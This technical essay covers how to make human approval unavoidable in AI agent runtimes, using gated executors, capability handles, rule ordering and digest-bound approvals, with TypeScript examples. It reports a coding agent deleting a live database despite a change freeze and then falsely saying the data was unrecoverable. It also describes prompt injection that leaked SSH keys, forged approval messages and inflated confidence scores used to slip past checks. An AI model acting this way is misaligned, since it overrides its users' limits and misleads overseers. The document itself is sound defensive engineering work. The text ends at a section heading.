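# Making approval unavoidable in an agent runtime: gated executors, capability handles and lint rules

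## Tool calls, side effects and the requirement that approval cannot be skipped

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program, the runtime, that acts on the model's requests. The runtime sends the model a task and a list of tools. A tool is a function in the runtime that the model can request, such as writing a file or running tests. The model replies with a tool call, which names one tool and supplies its arguments. The runtime executes the function and returns the result to the model. This cycle, which developers call the agent loop, repeats until the model makes no more requests.

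Some tools have side effects outside their own memory, such as writing a file, starting a process or sending a network request. Some of these are hard to undo, so many runtimes contain an approval gate, a step that allows, refuses or holds an action, either by a fixed rule or by asking a person. Adding a gate is easy, but ensuring that every side effect passes through it is much harder, because tools are ordinary code and can open a file at any time.

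### From model output to changed file

The model itself has no access to the disk. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request, and other code carries it out.

The running example is a small TypeScript agent with two tools. `write_report` saves text to a file, and `run_tests` starts the project's test command.

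```ts
import { writeFile } from "node:fs/promises";
import { execFile } from "node:child_process";
import { promisify } from "node:util";

type Tool = { needsApproval?: boolean; execute(args: any): Promise<string> };
type ToolCall = { name: string; args: any };

const tools: Record<string, Tool> = {
  write_report: {
    needsApproval: true,
    async execute({ path, text }) {
      await writeFile(path, text);
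      return `Wrote ${path}`;
    },
  },
  run_tests: {
    needsApproval: true,
    async execute() {
      const { stdout } = await promisify(execFile)("npm", ["test"]);
      return stdout;
    },
  },
};

async function handle(call: ToolCall) {
  const tool = tools[call.name];
  if (tool.needsApproval && !(await askPerson(call))) return "Refused";
  return tool.execute(call.args);
}
```

Suppose the user wants a summary of last night's test failures. The model returns a call to `write_report` with the path `reports/failures.md` and some text. In Anthropic's interface, this call arrives as a `tool_use` block. The block is only data, so the disk does not change unless the runtime acts on it. The function `handle` looks up the tool, finds that it needs approval, and shows the request to a person (`askPerson` stands for whatever prompt the runtime displays). If the person agrees, `handle`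 calls `execute`, which calls `writeFile`. Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, passes the request to the operating system, which confirms that the user's account may write to that folder and changes the file. The runtime then sends "Wrote reports/failures.md" back to the model as the result.

The approval check on this route is in one place, just before the call to `execute`. Commercial toolkits put it in much the same place. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, a developer sets `needsApproval: true` on a tool, such as one that cancels a customer's order, and the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the call. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, the pause also covers nested agents' tools, and the program can resume later from the same saved state. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, decides by type of tool whether to ask before an action runs. Anthropic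 also offers an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

Where the approval check goes sometimes depends on which loop the developer chose. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a ready-made loop that runs each tool as soon as the model calls it, and directs developers who want human approval to write their own loop.

### What the check leaves uncovered

The gate in `handle` controls whether `execute` starts, but not what `execute` does afterwards. `writeFile` takes a path and some text, and does not depend on `handle`.

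Suppose a colleague adds a third tool, `read_logs`, which needs no approval because it only reads. Months later, another colleague speeds it up by saving a cache file, which takes one import and one line. The tool now writes to disk on every call without an approval prompt. No one attacked the system, and a reviewer who looked only at `handle` would see no change.

The example's second weakness is that the type at the top makes `needsApproval` optional, so a tool runs without asking for approval if its author leaves the field out. The fix is to fail closed, which means refusing the action when a check is missing, broken or undecided. That would catch a forgotten flag but not the cache file, because `read_logs` would have an explicit `needsApproval: false` that was once accurate.

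Command tools are a worse problem because a check on file paths can miss them. enowX-Coder, a coding agent, needed a fix because its permission check worked on file paths and didn't cover its command tool. This gap is easy to leave. A path rule compares the path in a tool call with a list of permitted folders, which makes sense for `write_report`. But a command may have no path among its arguments, and the process it starts can still write wherever the user's account can. Adding a check to the command tool closes that gap, but new tools can be missed in the same way if someone still has to remember to connect each one.

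Even with the gate in place, the person approving `run_tests` sees only `npm test`. That command runs whatever is in the project's test files, which may include files the agent wrote minutes earlier.

### Ambient authority

Tools can act without the gate because of what security researchers call ambient authority. Miller, Yee and Shapiro define it in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. Their technical example is the Unix function `open()`, which succeeds or fails without the caller presenting any credentials with the request.

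`writeFile` works the same way. The caller supplies a path, which identifies a file but doesn't grant permission to write to it. That permission comes from the user account that runs the Node process. The loop, both tools and every installed package share that process, so the operating system receives the same request from the same account whether or not the write was approved.

Ambient authority also causes trouble when the tool's code isn't malicious. Miller and colleagues retell the story of the confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing authority it holds for another purpose. A compiler had permission to write to a file called BILL, which held billing records. A user could name BILL as the output file, and the compiler would use its own permission to overwrite the records. `write_report` has the same weakness, because the model picks the path and the tool can write to any file the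 user can change.

As a remedy, Miller and colleagues favour joining the name and the permission in one object, which they call a capability. A capability handle in an agent runtime likewise names a resource and permits its use, and tool code cannot create its own. `write_report` would receive a handle that permits writing `reports/failures.md` and nothing else.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

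The requirement that nothing should get past the check is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write a hostile program. Its answer was the reference monitor, the idea that the system should check every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that program's user may do. One can draw the list as a matrix, with programs and users down the side, resources along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson kept the idea separate from the hardware and software that implement it, and set three requirements for the implementation.

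- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the check, the check is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. This is the requirement that later authors call verifiability.

Under Anderson's requirement of constant invocation, if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. By that standard, every tool that imports the file library becomes part of the approval gate. A team can manage this with two short tools, but not with sixty tools and their dependencies. The sensible repair is to take direct access away from the tools. One component, the executor, then performs side effects on their behalf, and only a short list of trusted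 modules may call the file, process and network libraries. Anderson's development plan similarly called for security functions to sit in one or a few modules.

The study's example of failure fits the TypeScript agent rather well. The HIS 635, a mainframe of the period, had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, though, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement switched off, so the check lapsed when the program interacted with the outside world. GCOS III could not be relied on as the checking mechanism either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and a number of penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

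Complete mediation means that a system checks every access to every object for authority. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which applies these ideas to agents that load third-party skills, credits the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975). It requires checks even during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers tend to overlook. It also requires treating remembered authorization decisions with suspicion, because permissions change. In an agent runtime, the principle therefore covers code that runs when the program loads, a half-finished tool call that the runtime retries after a crash, and a stored "always allow".

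Several recent papers claim these properties for their agent monitors, and the claims depend on what counts as an access. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three for ARM, a monitor that runs in a separate process from the model. ARM is the only connection between the model's side and a tool server, so every tool call passes through it in the deployment the paper specifies. Each of its four layers of rules gives predictable answers and can be tested separately. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise puts its monitor where the agent invokes tools, and does not monitor operating system calls.

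Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) object in *KAIROS* that a monitor in this position covers only the tools' declared interface. Complete mediation then becomes an assumption about the deployment, and the monitor cannot check what a script does when the agent writes and runs it. They instead put the entire agent inside a small virtual machine and check file and network operations as they leave it.

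The objection is correct that a gate on tool calls gives complete mediation only of tool calls, while the user cares about side effects. But a check at the outer boundary loses the link between a side effect and the tool call that caused it. In Hempel and colleagues' design, an event at that boundary records only a channel, a direction, an operation, a target and some content. A person can probably judge "save the failure summary as a report" more easily than a bare file write, which is a reason to keep a gate in the runtime and to weaken the assumption it relies on by removing the tools' own routes to the disk.

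### Three sources of failure

How much protection this gives depends on what goes wrong. Anderson complained that the commercial systems of 1972 guarded only against accidents, because their designers had never considered a deliberate attack. An agent runtime has to handle accidents, deliberate attacks, and a case in between.

A developer can forget the approval check. The cache file in `read_logs` and a missing flag are both examples. Such mistakes are common but easy to find, because the developer has no reason to hide them and the import is usually visible at the top of the file.

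A model can be misled by text it reads and make a bad request, even when its tools work as intended. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for tool-using agents, lists web pages, documents, repositories, tool responses and other agents as possible sources of such text. Hempel and colleagues recount how attackers used the contents of a repository to extract private SSH keys, the credentials for logging in to other machines, through a coding assistant. The bad request still reaches the gate, so the outcome depends on whoever decides there. *Agenra* (2026), which proves properties of an authorisation system for agents, acknowledges that its monitor confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but relies on the reviewer's judgement without checking it.

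The remaining source is hostile tool or package code. *Agentao* considers the possibility that tool providers are compromised or malicious, and Anderson worried about "trap doors" in software that the manufacturer maintained. Hostile code can act as soon as the runtime loads it, without a tool call. It may also be able to alter the gate, because they share a process, so a check inside that process is not tamper-proof against it. Such code belongs in a separate process with its own limits.

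Approval is meant to protect against a misled model by requiring a rule or a person to check a request before it can cause a side effect. Capability handles are meant mainly to protect against developer mistakes. If a tool's author forgets about approval, the tool cannot write files without a handle, provided that it also cannot use the file library directly. Lint rules, which automatically check source code before a team merges or builds it, are also meant to catch mistakes, and they block access to the library by rejecting tools that import it. Sandboxes, the limits that an operating system places on a process whatever its code tries to do, are meant to protect against hostile code. Of the four, only sandboxes still apply inside the process that `run_tests` starts.

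## How a single executor takes a request from proposal to action

In this design, the executor takes over the part of each tool that touches the disk or starts a process. A tool works out what it wants done and returns a description of it, and the executor decides whether to do it. Rewritten that way, the example agent looks like this (`pathAndText` and `noArgs` stand for functions that check the shape of the arguments):

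```ts
type Action =
  | { kind: "read"; path: string }
  | { kind: "write"; path: string; text: string }
  | { kind: "start"; program: string; args: string[] };

type Tool = { parse(raw: unknown): any; plan(args: any): Action };

const tools = new Map<string, Tool>([
  ["write_report", { parse: pathAndText,
    plan: ({ path, text }) => ({ kind: "write", path, text }) }],
  ["read_logs", { parse: noArgs,
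    plan: () => ({ kind: "read", path: "logs/latest.txt" }) }],
  ["run_tests", { parse: noArgs,
    plan: () => ({ kind: "start", program: "npm", args: ["test"] }) }],
]);

async function decide(call: ToolCall, session: Session) {
  try {
    const tool = tools.get(call.name);
    if (!tool) return { verdict: "deny" };
    const action = tool.plan(tool.parse(call.args));
    const risk = classify(action);
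    let verdict = applyRules(action, risk, session); // allow, deny or ask
    if (verdict === "ask") verdict = await askPerson(action, risk);
    return { action, verdict };
  } catch {
    return { verdict: "deny" };
  }
}

async function execute(call: ToolCall, session: Session) {
  const { action, verdict } = await decide(call, session);
  await record({ call, action, verdict });
  if (verdict !== "allow") return "Refused";
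  const outcome = await perform(action).catch((e) => `Failed: ${e}`);
  await record({ call, outcome });
  return outcome;
}
```

### The steps for one call

To write the summary of last night's test failures, the model calls `write_report` with the path `reports/failures.md` and some text. The executor looks up the name and parses the arguments. If the text is missing or the path is a number, the executor stops the call. At this point, *Agentao* also attaches a stable identifier to each call, so the runtime can later match a decision to its result even when model providers format their calls differently.

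Next, `plan` turns the arguments into one of three typed requests: read a path, write a path or start a process. Nothing on the disk has changed yet. The executor then classifies the risk by the kind of request rather than by a label like the stale one on `read_logs`. To save a cache file, a tool has to return a write request, which the executor treats as a write whatever the tool is called. A tool that needs several actions in turn can be a generator function, which gives the executor one request at a time and receives each result before it continues. `plan` is still ordinary code, so someone could import the file library inside it unless lint rules or a type system prevent that.

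Processes are harder to classify because `npm test` may do anything that the test files do. Rules that match a command's text help only a little. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code command rule covers the form the model usually writes but can miss the same program started another way, and it recommends a sandbox where the limit has to hold. In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. The example's start request keeps the program and its arguments as separate values, so the executor has no shell syntax to interpret. The executor can treat every start as high risk unless a rule names that exact command.

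The rules then return "allow", "deny" or "ask". On "ask", a person sees the request itself, and their answer must apply only to that exact request, not to any later variation. Any answer other than "allow", including an error or an empty reply, counts as a refusal.

The executor writes to its log before and after it acts. If the first log entry fails, the exception stops the action too. *Agentao* is stricter and requires every call that runs to log a decision, a start and an end, in that order. A refused call must log a decision and a "cancelled" outcome. If an operator finds a decision without an outcome, the runtime probably crashed partway through, and someone should check the file.

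### Rule order and defaults

The result of `applyRules` can depend on the order in which it checks the rules. Docker's *Permissions*, the documentation for Docker's agent runtime, sets the order as deny, then allow, then ask. A rule names a tool and can also match argument values, such as any write under a certain folder. If no rule matches, the decision depends on the session's safety mode and on whether the runtime has labelled the call safe, destructive or unknown. The runtime labels `ls` safe, for example, along with any tool that its author has marked read-only.

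| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| strict | ask | ask | ask |
| balanced | allow | ask | ask |
| restricted | allow | deny | deny |
| autonomous | allow | allow | allow |

By default, the executor runs read-only tools without a prompt and prompts for approval before running any other tool. The restricted mode is for unattended runs, where nobody is available to answer a prompt.

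Suppose a team allows writes under `reports/` and then adds an ask rule for `reports/public/`, because a web server publishes that folder. In Docker Agent, the new rule does nothing because the allow rule matches first, and Docker advises narrowing the allow rule. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask, then allow, so the same pair produces a prompt. Anthropic notes that a more specific rule gets no priority, so an allow rule can't make an exception to an ask or deny rule. That is sometimes annoying, but it means a badly written rule causes an extra prompt instead of an unreviewed publication, which seems better for an approval gate.

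Docker merges the user's rules with those of the agent's author, and a deny from either side stands. The author can also set a default mode, which applies only if the user hasn't chosen one. An agent configuration downloaded from the internet can therefore start in autonomous mode and run every call without asking.

In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software as Claude Code, `allowed_tools` lists the tools that run without a permission prompt, but it doesn't restrict the agent to those tools. In Anthropic's example, a developer lists only `Read` and also turns on the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and the SDK still approves shell commands and file writes. Developers can also supply their own approval function, but it runs last, after hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the mode and allow rules. The SDK skips this function for any tool call that an earlier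 step has approved, so a developer who wants to check every call has to use a hook.

*Agentao* bases its modes on the kind of work the agent is doing. Read-only mode blocks any tool that lacks a read-only flag. Workspace-write allows controlled edits in the project, requires confirmation for broad shell or network actions and blocks destructive commands. Full-access allows ordinary actions but keeps some checks on high-risk ones. Plan mode lets the agent inspect and plan, but not write files, write to its long-term memory or change tasks.

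The order of checks beneath these modes is mostly cautious. Agentao starts with a fixed list of unsafe actions, then applies the read-only check, denials set for this run, the host application's rules and the mode's rules, in that order. If nothing matches, it allows the call unless the tool carries a flag requiring confirmation. This last step has the same fault as the optional `needsApproval` in the first version of the example, although the paper calls the procedure conservative. Changing the final "allow" to "ask", or to "deny" in unattended runs, would fix it.

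### Keeping the model out of the decision

A rule can give the wrong result if it relies on facts supplied by the model, because a misled model can supply false ones. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) describes a runtime where the model plans a set of tool calls and a separate layer schedules and checks them. The gate in that layer uses four facts that the model doesn't set.

- **Scope** is a list of tools the agent may use, with an optional cap on how much impact each may have. The operator's policy sets it, and the gate refuses any tool missing from the list.
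- **Intent** is a ceiling for the current task, set by whatever started it. A routine scheduled job gets 0 (observe), a human operator gets 1 (operate), and an explicit override gets 2.
- **Impact** is a number that the tool's author declares in code: 0 for a read, 1 for a write, 2 for a deletion. It can depend on the arguments.
- **Clearance** is a yes or no from an outside service, which receives the tool's name, its arguments and the caller's identity. If the service is unreachable or too slow, the answer is no.

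For a tool *t* with arguments *p* and user *u*, the call runs only if all three of these conditions hold:

```text
t ∈ S
I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)
C(t, p, u) = allow
```

*S* is the scope, *I* the impact, σ the intent ceiling, *c* the cap for that tool and *C* the clearance. The gate runs its checks from fastest to slowest, starting with a list lookup, then an integer comparison and, if the call passes both, a network request.

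In the example agent, a nightly job would run at intent 0. `read_logs` has impact 0, so it would go on to clearance, but `write_report` has impact 1, so the gate would block it. Hostile text in the logs could lead the model to request the write anyway, but the gate would still block it because nothing the model writes can raise the ceiling. If the team wants a nightly report, someone has to raise that job's ceiling in its configuration.

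The gate's main weakness is how it determines impact. KAIJU's tools perform their own actions, so the gate relies on the impact number set by each tool's author, which can become outdated, as the label on `read_logs` did. Deriving impact from a typed request avoids this problem for file operations. For shell commands, KAIJU matches patterns in the text, and Guerin and Guerin acknowledge that they haven't formally verified the gate. Their experiments compare KAIJU's speed and task completion with those of an ordinary agent loop, but don't measure how many bad calls the gate stops or how many good ones it blocks.

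*Agentao* describes a customer support agent that may send a reply without review if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The model supplies that argument, so a misled model can write 0.95 and send the message, even though the paper presents the design as separating the model's judgement from the host's authorization. Computing the score outside the model would fix this, as would basing the decision on something the host already knows, such as whether the reply promises a refund above a fixed amount.

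The two systems also differ in how they report a refusal to the model. KAIJU (Guerin and Guerin) makes a blocked call look like any other failure, because a model that sees the reason can keep rephrasing its request until something passes. Agentao returns a message stating that the runtime denied the call and that the model shouldn't try to get the same result by other means. In KAIJU, however, a failure triggers a repair step in which the model proposes different arguments or another tool, so a deliberate refusal can set off a search for alternatives. Every alternative goes through the gate, so the harm is limited if the rules are complete. Where a person is answering the prompts, Agentao's approach is probably better, since the person would otherwise have to refuse the same thing several times in different forms.

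### Offering a tool and authorizing a call

The runtime partly controls which tools the model requests through the list of tools it sends. The model is unlikely to request `write_report` if that tool isn't on the list. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the list, whereas a rule for certain arguments leaves the tool listed and blocks matching calls.

But a team that offers `write_report` has only settled that the agent may write some reports. It hasn't settled whether this call may overwrite this file. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, checked whether popular toolkits make the second decision, by reading fixed versions of the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents make payments. (The "capability gates" of the title are lists of available tools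 and have nothing to do with capability handles.)

All three toolkits control which tools the agent has, but by default none of them checks the argument values against a policy and refuses calls that fail. LangChain looks up the requested tool by name, commonly validates the shape of the input, and runs the tool. It includes a human approval step only if a developer adds one. LlamaIndex also confirms that the name exists, then calls the function with the model's arguments; a person is involved only if the tool's author wrote that in. Stripe's toolkit offers a list of permitted actions and keys with restricted powers, and within those limits it passes on the amount and customer the model chose.

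The audit covers default paths in public code, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. Stripe's servers may well apply further checks that aren't visible in that code. Mellafe Zuvic found that the toolkits leave this decision to the developer, who may reasonably assume that a validated call is an authorized one. Validation can confirm that an account number is correctly formatted, but not that the agent should pay that account.

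The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a function that sits between the model and the tools. It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list. For a listed tool, it compares the restricted arguments with approved values, so a payout can go only to an account that the operator has verified. For payments, it also checks the amount against a ceiling. If an action must not happen twice, it requires an idempotency key, a token that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request. The key must come from the runtime, not the model. ScopeGate refuses any request that fails a check or causes an error during one. No part of the policy may come from model output, even if an operator drafts the policy in advance, because text that misled the model could then have shaped the policy too.

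In an early prototype, a check like this failed open because of a bug. The code refused an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling, so it let through NaN ("not a number"), which isn't greater than anything. The corrected version allows only a finite amount between zero and the ceiling. Throughout an executor, it is useful to define the condition for allowing an action and refuse anything that doesn't meet it.

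Mellafe Zuvic, who created ScopeGate, ran small tests in which it refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set and all 29 that a second model produced over 40 attempts. It refused none of the ten legitimate calls, but ten are too few to give a good estimate of how often it would refuse legitimate calls in daily work.

### Where to put the gate

A gate can wrap each tool separately, sit in a central dispatcher that every call passes through, or run in its own process. These designs differ in practice when a developer adds a tool and forgets to register it with the gate.

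When each tool has its own approval wrapper, a tool that someone forgets to wrap runs without approval. OpenAI's approval setting has the same risk because developers set it separately for each tool. A team can reduce the risk by making the build fail when the setting is missing, but someone still has to choose the right value and keep it correct.

With a central dispatcher, the default determines what happens when a developer forgets to list a tool. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the reference page for the toolkit's optional approval step, a tool with no entry in the approval map runs automatically. Strands Agents, another agent toolkit, has a similar central handler, but it prompts for approval of every tool that isn't on a list of exceptions. A developer who forgets to list a tool there gets an unnecessary prompt and will notice it the first time the tool runs.

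One product can use both defaults. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that sorts tools into read, write and delete, and by default asks for approval before using the last two. If the service that holds the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools. But according to the same page, a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow", so a gap in the configuration can let a tool through.

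Running the gate in a separate process can make a forgotten tool harmless. If only the gate's process holds the payment key, a tool that nobody registered can't pay. Mellafe Zuvic describes two such arrangements, a proxy on the same machine and a central gateway for outgoing traffic, alongside a version inside the application, and argues that all three are equally secure as long as every side effect passes through the check. The tests used only the version inside the application. Routing every side effect through the check is hard, because if the agent's process keeps its own access to the disk, a forgotten tool can write a file without contacting the gate. A separate process therefore protects local files only if the tools run under an account, or in a sandbox, that can't write to the project. Moving only the decision elsewhere, as KAIJU does with clearance, keeps the policy away from the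 agent, but the runtime still has to enforce the decision.

For the example agent, a central dispatcher that asks for approval by default is enough to catch a forgotten registration. A team that installs tools from strangers also needs the separate process, because the code may be hostile.

### Other routes to an action

`execute` has to receive every action, including those started by code outside the main agent loop. KAIJU applies the same gate to calls from the original plan, calls the model adds when it revises the plan, and calls an observer injects partway through.

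An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which then makes its own tool calls. Approving the handover shouldn't approve those calls. In Docker, the sub-agent inherits the current session's safety mode. In Anthropic's SDK, a sub-agent stays in plan mode if the main session is in it, even when its own definition specifies a looser mode. Inheritance can also loosen controls. Anthropic warns that a sub-agent of a session that bypasses approval prompts gets the same broad access, possibly with less restrictive instructions. It would be safer to give the sub-agent the stricter of its own setting and the session's.

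Hooks are functions that run before or after a tool call, often to log it or adjust its arguments. If a hook changes a path after the rules have approved it, the call runs with a path the rules never checked. Docker Agent runs its main rewriting hooks before any check, and if a later hook rewrites the arguments, it repeats the mandatory checks and applies the rules again. In the Claude SDK, a hook can refuse a call, but its approval doesn't override a matching deny or ask rule. Hooks can also have side effects, such as saving a log file, which should go through the executor as typed requests.

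When a call is retried, the first approval may cover the new attempt, or the person may have to approve again. In LangChain's newer mode, which pauses separately for each call, this depends on the order in which the developer lists the approval and retry steps. LangChain recommends putting the approval step outside the retry step, so that one approval covers all the attempts; in the reverse order, the person gets a new prompt for each attempt. One approval is reasonable for rewriting the same report, but a payment that timed out may already have gone through, so a second attempt needs either an idempotency key or a new decision. LangChain also reruns the developer's rule for whether a call needs review when the agent resumes. If the rule then returns a different answer, the tool can run even though the person rejected it, so the rule must depend only on things that stay the same. An executor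 avoids this problem by storing the first verdict and letting nothing later turn a refusal into an approval.

Externally hosted tools are the hardest to control, because some never reach the local program as a request. Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, a guide to running OpenAI agents on Temporal's workflow system, explains that tools hosted by OpenAI run at the model provider as part of the model call, so the action is over by the time the response arrives. OpenAI lets developers require approval for hosted servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, but its hosted shell environments don't support the approval settings. The local executor can still control which hosted tools are available, because the model call is itself a network request that lists them. The executor can block any request that offers a hosted tool the operator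 hasn't approved. This doesn't control individual actions, so a team that needs to approve each one has to run the tool locally.

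## Binding an approval to the exact action that runs

When the executor asks a person to approve a request, the answer can take minutes or hours. Meanwhile, the model may propose a different version of the call, other processes may edit files, and a second request for the same tool may arrive. When the approval arrives, the executor has to determine which request it applies to and whether that request would still do the same thing.

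An approval recorded only under the tool's name isn't tied to a specific action. Suppose a person approves a `write_report` call that saves `reports/failures.md`, and the executor records only the tool's name. The next call can then overwrite `package.json` without a prompt. In *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, Das (2026) gives the example of a support agent whose permission to refund 12.00 must not cover a refund of 1,200.00.

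Approving a goal leaves even more of the action unspecified. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes how a coding agent on Replit erased a live database in July 2025, including records on about 1,200 executives. The user had repeatedly declared a freeze on changes, but the agent held working credentials for the database, and nobody saw the exact change before it ran.

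### One approval, step by step

The executor first writes out everything that determines what the action will do. For a file write, the path and the text may be enough. The test command needs more than `npm test`:

```json
{
  "kind": "start",
  "program": "/usr/local/lib/node_modules/npm/bin/npm-cli.js",
  "args": ["test"],
  "cwd": "/home/ana/shop",
  "env": { "CI": "true", "PATH": "/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin" },
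  "files": { "package.json": "sha256:5e0c..." }
}
```

- `program` is the full path after following any links. The bare name `npm` could lead to a different file if someone installed another program under that name.
- `args` is the argument list. One extra argument can turn a test run into a run that overwrites the stored expected results.
- `cwd` is the working directory. npm takes the test script from the project it finds there, so the same command in another folder runs another project's script.
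- `env` is the environment, a set of named values that the new process receives. `PATH` lists the folders where the system looks for programs, and npm needs it to find Node. The executor should pass a short, fixed environment instead of its own, which may contain passwords.
- `files` identifies the contents of `package.json`, because that file defines what `test` means. If the agent can write to the program file, that file belongs here too.

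The executor then puts this description into canonical form, so that the same request always produces the same bytes. JSON allows any key order and extra spaces, and the JSON Canonicalization Scheme fixes both. The arguments must keep their order and boundaries, since joining them with spaces would make the single argument `a b` look like two. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns the bytes into a digest, a short value that in practice no other request shares.

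In the code below, `StartRequest` is the type of the JSON above, and `describe` builds such a description by looking up the paths and reading the files.

```ts
const digest = (r: StartRequest) =>
  createHash("sha256").update(canonicalJson(r)).digest("hex");

const approvals = new Map<string, { digest: string; expires: number }>();

async function approve(request: StartRequest) {
  const shown = digest(request);
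  if ((await askPerson(request)) !== "allow") return undefined;
  const id = randomUUID();
  approvals.set(id, { digest: shown, expires: Date.now() + 15 * 60_000 });
  return id;
}

async function runApproved(id: string, action: Action) {
  const current = await describe(action); // look everything up again
  const approval = approvals.get(id);
  approvals.delete(id);                   // one use, whatever happens next
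  if (!approval || Date.now() > approval.expires) return "Refused";
  if (digest(current) !== approval.digest) return "Refused";
  const outcome = await start(current).catch((e) => `Failed: ${e}`);
  await record({ id, current, outcome });
  return outcome;
}
```

The approval prompt has to show every field the digest covers, because nobody can judge a request from its digest. If the prompt shows `npm test` but omits the folder, the person approves the command without knowing where it will run. For a long file, a diff against the old version is easier to read than the full text.

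The 15-minute limit comes from the UT Austin slides, which also recommend rechecking any facts the decision depended on. In their example, an agent may publish a make-up quiz only if no student has attempted it. If something has changed, the program should stop and submit a new approval request.

`runApproved` deletes the approval before it starts the command. Node runs the lookup and the deletion without interruption, so two simultaneous calls can't both use the same approval. Several executor processes would need a shared store with the same guarantee. A crash after the deletion but before the command starts uses up the approval without running the command, which is safer than running it twice.

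The approval must be a record that the executor keeps, because anyone can write the words "the reviewer approved this". In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried forged approval messages on agents built with four frameworks. The forgeries worked in all four when the agent relied on the text, but failed when a coordinator checked a structured record.

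The last step is to record what happened, and an agent's own account is poor evidence of that. After the Replit deletion, the agent reported that the data was unrecoverable, but restoring it worked.

### OpenClaw's exec approvals

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a deployed design of this kind. OpenClaw is an open-source agent runtime that people can control from chat apps such as Slack and Telegram. Its central process, the gateway, can run commands on its own machine or send them to other machines, called nodes.

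When a command needs approval in OpenClaw, the tool immediately returns an identifier for the pending request. By default the request expires after 30 minutes, and OpenClaw treats a lack of response as a refusal. An answer must give the identifier of a pending request, and "allow-once" covers only that command. OpenClaw also checks who sent the answer, so someone who sees the prompt in a group chat doesn't automatically get to answer it.

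For a command on a node, OpenClaw prepares one plan, stores it with the approval request and runs the stored plan after approval. If the caller has changed the command, the working directory or the session in the meantime, the gateway rejects the run as a mismatch.

OpenClaw always binds each approval to the exact arguments, working directory and environment. On the gateway, it also records every program in an ordinary launch chain, including wrappers such as `timeout`. Just before launch, it checks each program's resolved path again and, if the file is writable, a digest of its contents. It therefore stops the run if a new program with the same name appears earlier on `PATH`. If the command runs a script directly, as `node check.js` does, OpenClaw tries to take a snapshot of the script and refuses to continue if the file changes after approval.

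`npm test` fails these checks. OpenClaw refuses an approval-backed run when it can't identify exactly one local file that the command will execute, as with package scripts. It recommends a sandbox, a separate machine or an explicit standing rule for such commands. The refusal is inconvenient for developers, who run package scripts often, but an approval tied to one file would wrongly suggest that someone had also approved the tests.

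OpenClaw presents these approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution. They don't separate one user from another or make the disk read-only, and an approved command can change any file that the machine's or sandbox's permissions allow. The script snapshot is a best effort because a script can load other files.

If a remote command runs inside a shell wrapper, OpenClaw starts checking the inner programs only when the approved request reaches the node, so it misses any program replaced while the person was deciding whether to approve it. Sending remote commands without a wrapper avoids this problem because OpenClaw pins the program of a direct command.

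### The tool-dispatch finality drafts

Das, an independent inventor, has proposed a similar sequence as a common format for agent runtimes. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* sets out the general design, and *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) applies it to the tool-call formats of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Model Context Protocol. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. They have no standing as standards and carry the usual notice to cite them only as "work in progress".

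In the drafts, a model's tool call has no effect until one component validates it and issues an authority for that exact call. The component that runs the tool compares the authority with the live call, then uses up the authority and runs the tool in one indivisible step. The authority covers more than the TypeScript digest, including the source of the instruction, the number of agents that passed it on and the version of the policy in force. A policy change therefore voids every approval still waiting.

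Some of the rules cover details that are easy to get wrong. OpenAI's interface delivers arguments as a JSON string, so the runtime has to parse it before canonicalizing and hashing the contents. The runtime must not act on a call that is still streaming in. If one message contains several calls, each needs its own approval. After a timeout, the runtime may retry under the same approval only if that approval is still unused. Version 03 of the second draft, announced in the IETF's *I-D Action*, adds a signed receipt for every decision and treats a missing receipt as grounds for refusal.

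The instruction's source is probably the least practical field. A coding agent reads the user's request along with dozens of repository files, and the runtime can't easily determine which of them led to a particular call. Das recommends refusing or escalating high-risk calls of unknown origin, which could create a great many approval prompts.

### The gap between check and use

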